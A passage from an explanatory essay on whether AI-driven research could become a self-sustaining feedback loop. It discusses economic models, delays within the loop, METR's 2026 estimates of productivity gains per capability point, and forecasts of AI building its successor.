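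AI researchers might also get more from each experiment by choosing experiments more carefully, or by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they would work at full size. If a run a thousandth of the full size gave a reliable answer, a developer could test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-size run. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether growth eventually explodes in Whitfill and Wu's model. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, as the transformer's did, are the hardest to judge from small tests.

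Developers could measure σ much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computation. That would be expensive, so a company could instead vary the amount of AI labor, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### Delays within the loop

A loop strong enough to sustain growth can still grow slowly if each round takes a long time. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. The pile therefore doubled its output only every two minutes, which gave Fermi time to shut it down. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost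 immediately, had reached the same multiplication factor on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Slow experiments or the need to build new equipment could hold back an AI feedback loop in the same way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for one round of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date, a possibility that he thinks most models neglect.

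In the table above, an r of 1.2 shortens each doubling by about 13%. After twenty doublings, the next one takes less than six days. In that time, developers could perhaps install faster software for running an existing model, but a new design might need months of training. They could save time by training smaller models, but these would be somewhat less capable. The simple equation leaves out training time, so it overestimates how long the acceleration would last.

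AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary growth spurts. If two necessary processes each use half of a model's computation and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the programs that control a chip's basic operations already use 50% of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient.

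Better algorithms might also need more training compute before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect. Capability cannot exceed T², however good the software becomes. The actual relationship is probably less strict, but the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales is evidence that the benefit of better software depends at least partly on training compute.

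Developers may have focused on methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep buying more chips. If they could no longer add hardware, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of what they had. We can't tell from the past record how many such methods exist, because leading developers have not had to work for years without more computation.

### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

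Cunningham and Whitfill complain in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that people often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. The broadest definition covers almost any technology that helps to improve itself, including Tyler's computers. They ask more narrowly whether AI progress would speed up if developers stopped adding people, chips and other outside resources.

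They estimate how much AI must help with research for that to happen. The loop accelerates if

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On average, a model gains one point when its effective compute rises by about 17%. If r is 1, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if adopting the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

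Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rose by about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming tool, Claude Code. Studies from that time disagreed about whether AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about 11-fold.

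The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In an early 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same range. These figures describe what people can do with AI, but research also depends on experiments. If people's work accounts for a third of research input, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

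Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the 9% estimate that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. That conclusion depends on an r of 1. If Ho's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year is right and research input tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then be enough if it applied to research as a whole. But at 3% per point, the loop would still fall short.

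The average since February 2025 could also understate the effect of the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Several other figures point to a growing contribution from AI, though all of them come from the companies that develop it:

| Measure | Reported change | Source of the figure |
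|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research decisions in which Claude beat human researchers | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computation used for internal AI coding | 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |

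None of these measures the speed of research. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries. The share of computation spent on AI coding measures an input to research, and it could rise 100-fold from almost nothing and still be small. Its growth suggests that OpenAI found the work worth more than other uses of its chips. But if research input grew that much faster while software kept improving at the same rate as before, r would be lower than the earlier figures imply.

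Tests of the models show uneven abilities. Developers report that their models usually outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but fail most complex debugging tasks. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled by November 2026, which is more direct evidence of acceleration. But Anthropic was also adding chips rapidly, so the estimate doesn't show whether progress would accelerate on fixed hardware.

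Forecasts of when AI might transform its own development differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In May 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its successor without help by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Clark's prediction could come true without that acceleration, because an AI that builds its successor might take as long as people do or need just as many chips.

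Software research could also accelerate without much effect on other work. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in fields where computers can check the answers than across all of AI's abilities. AI might then improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work whose results are expensive or difficult to judge.
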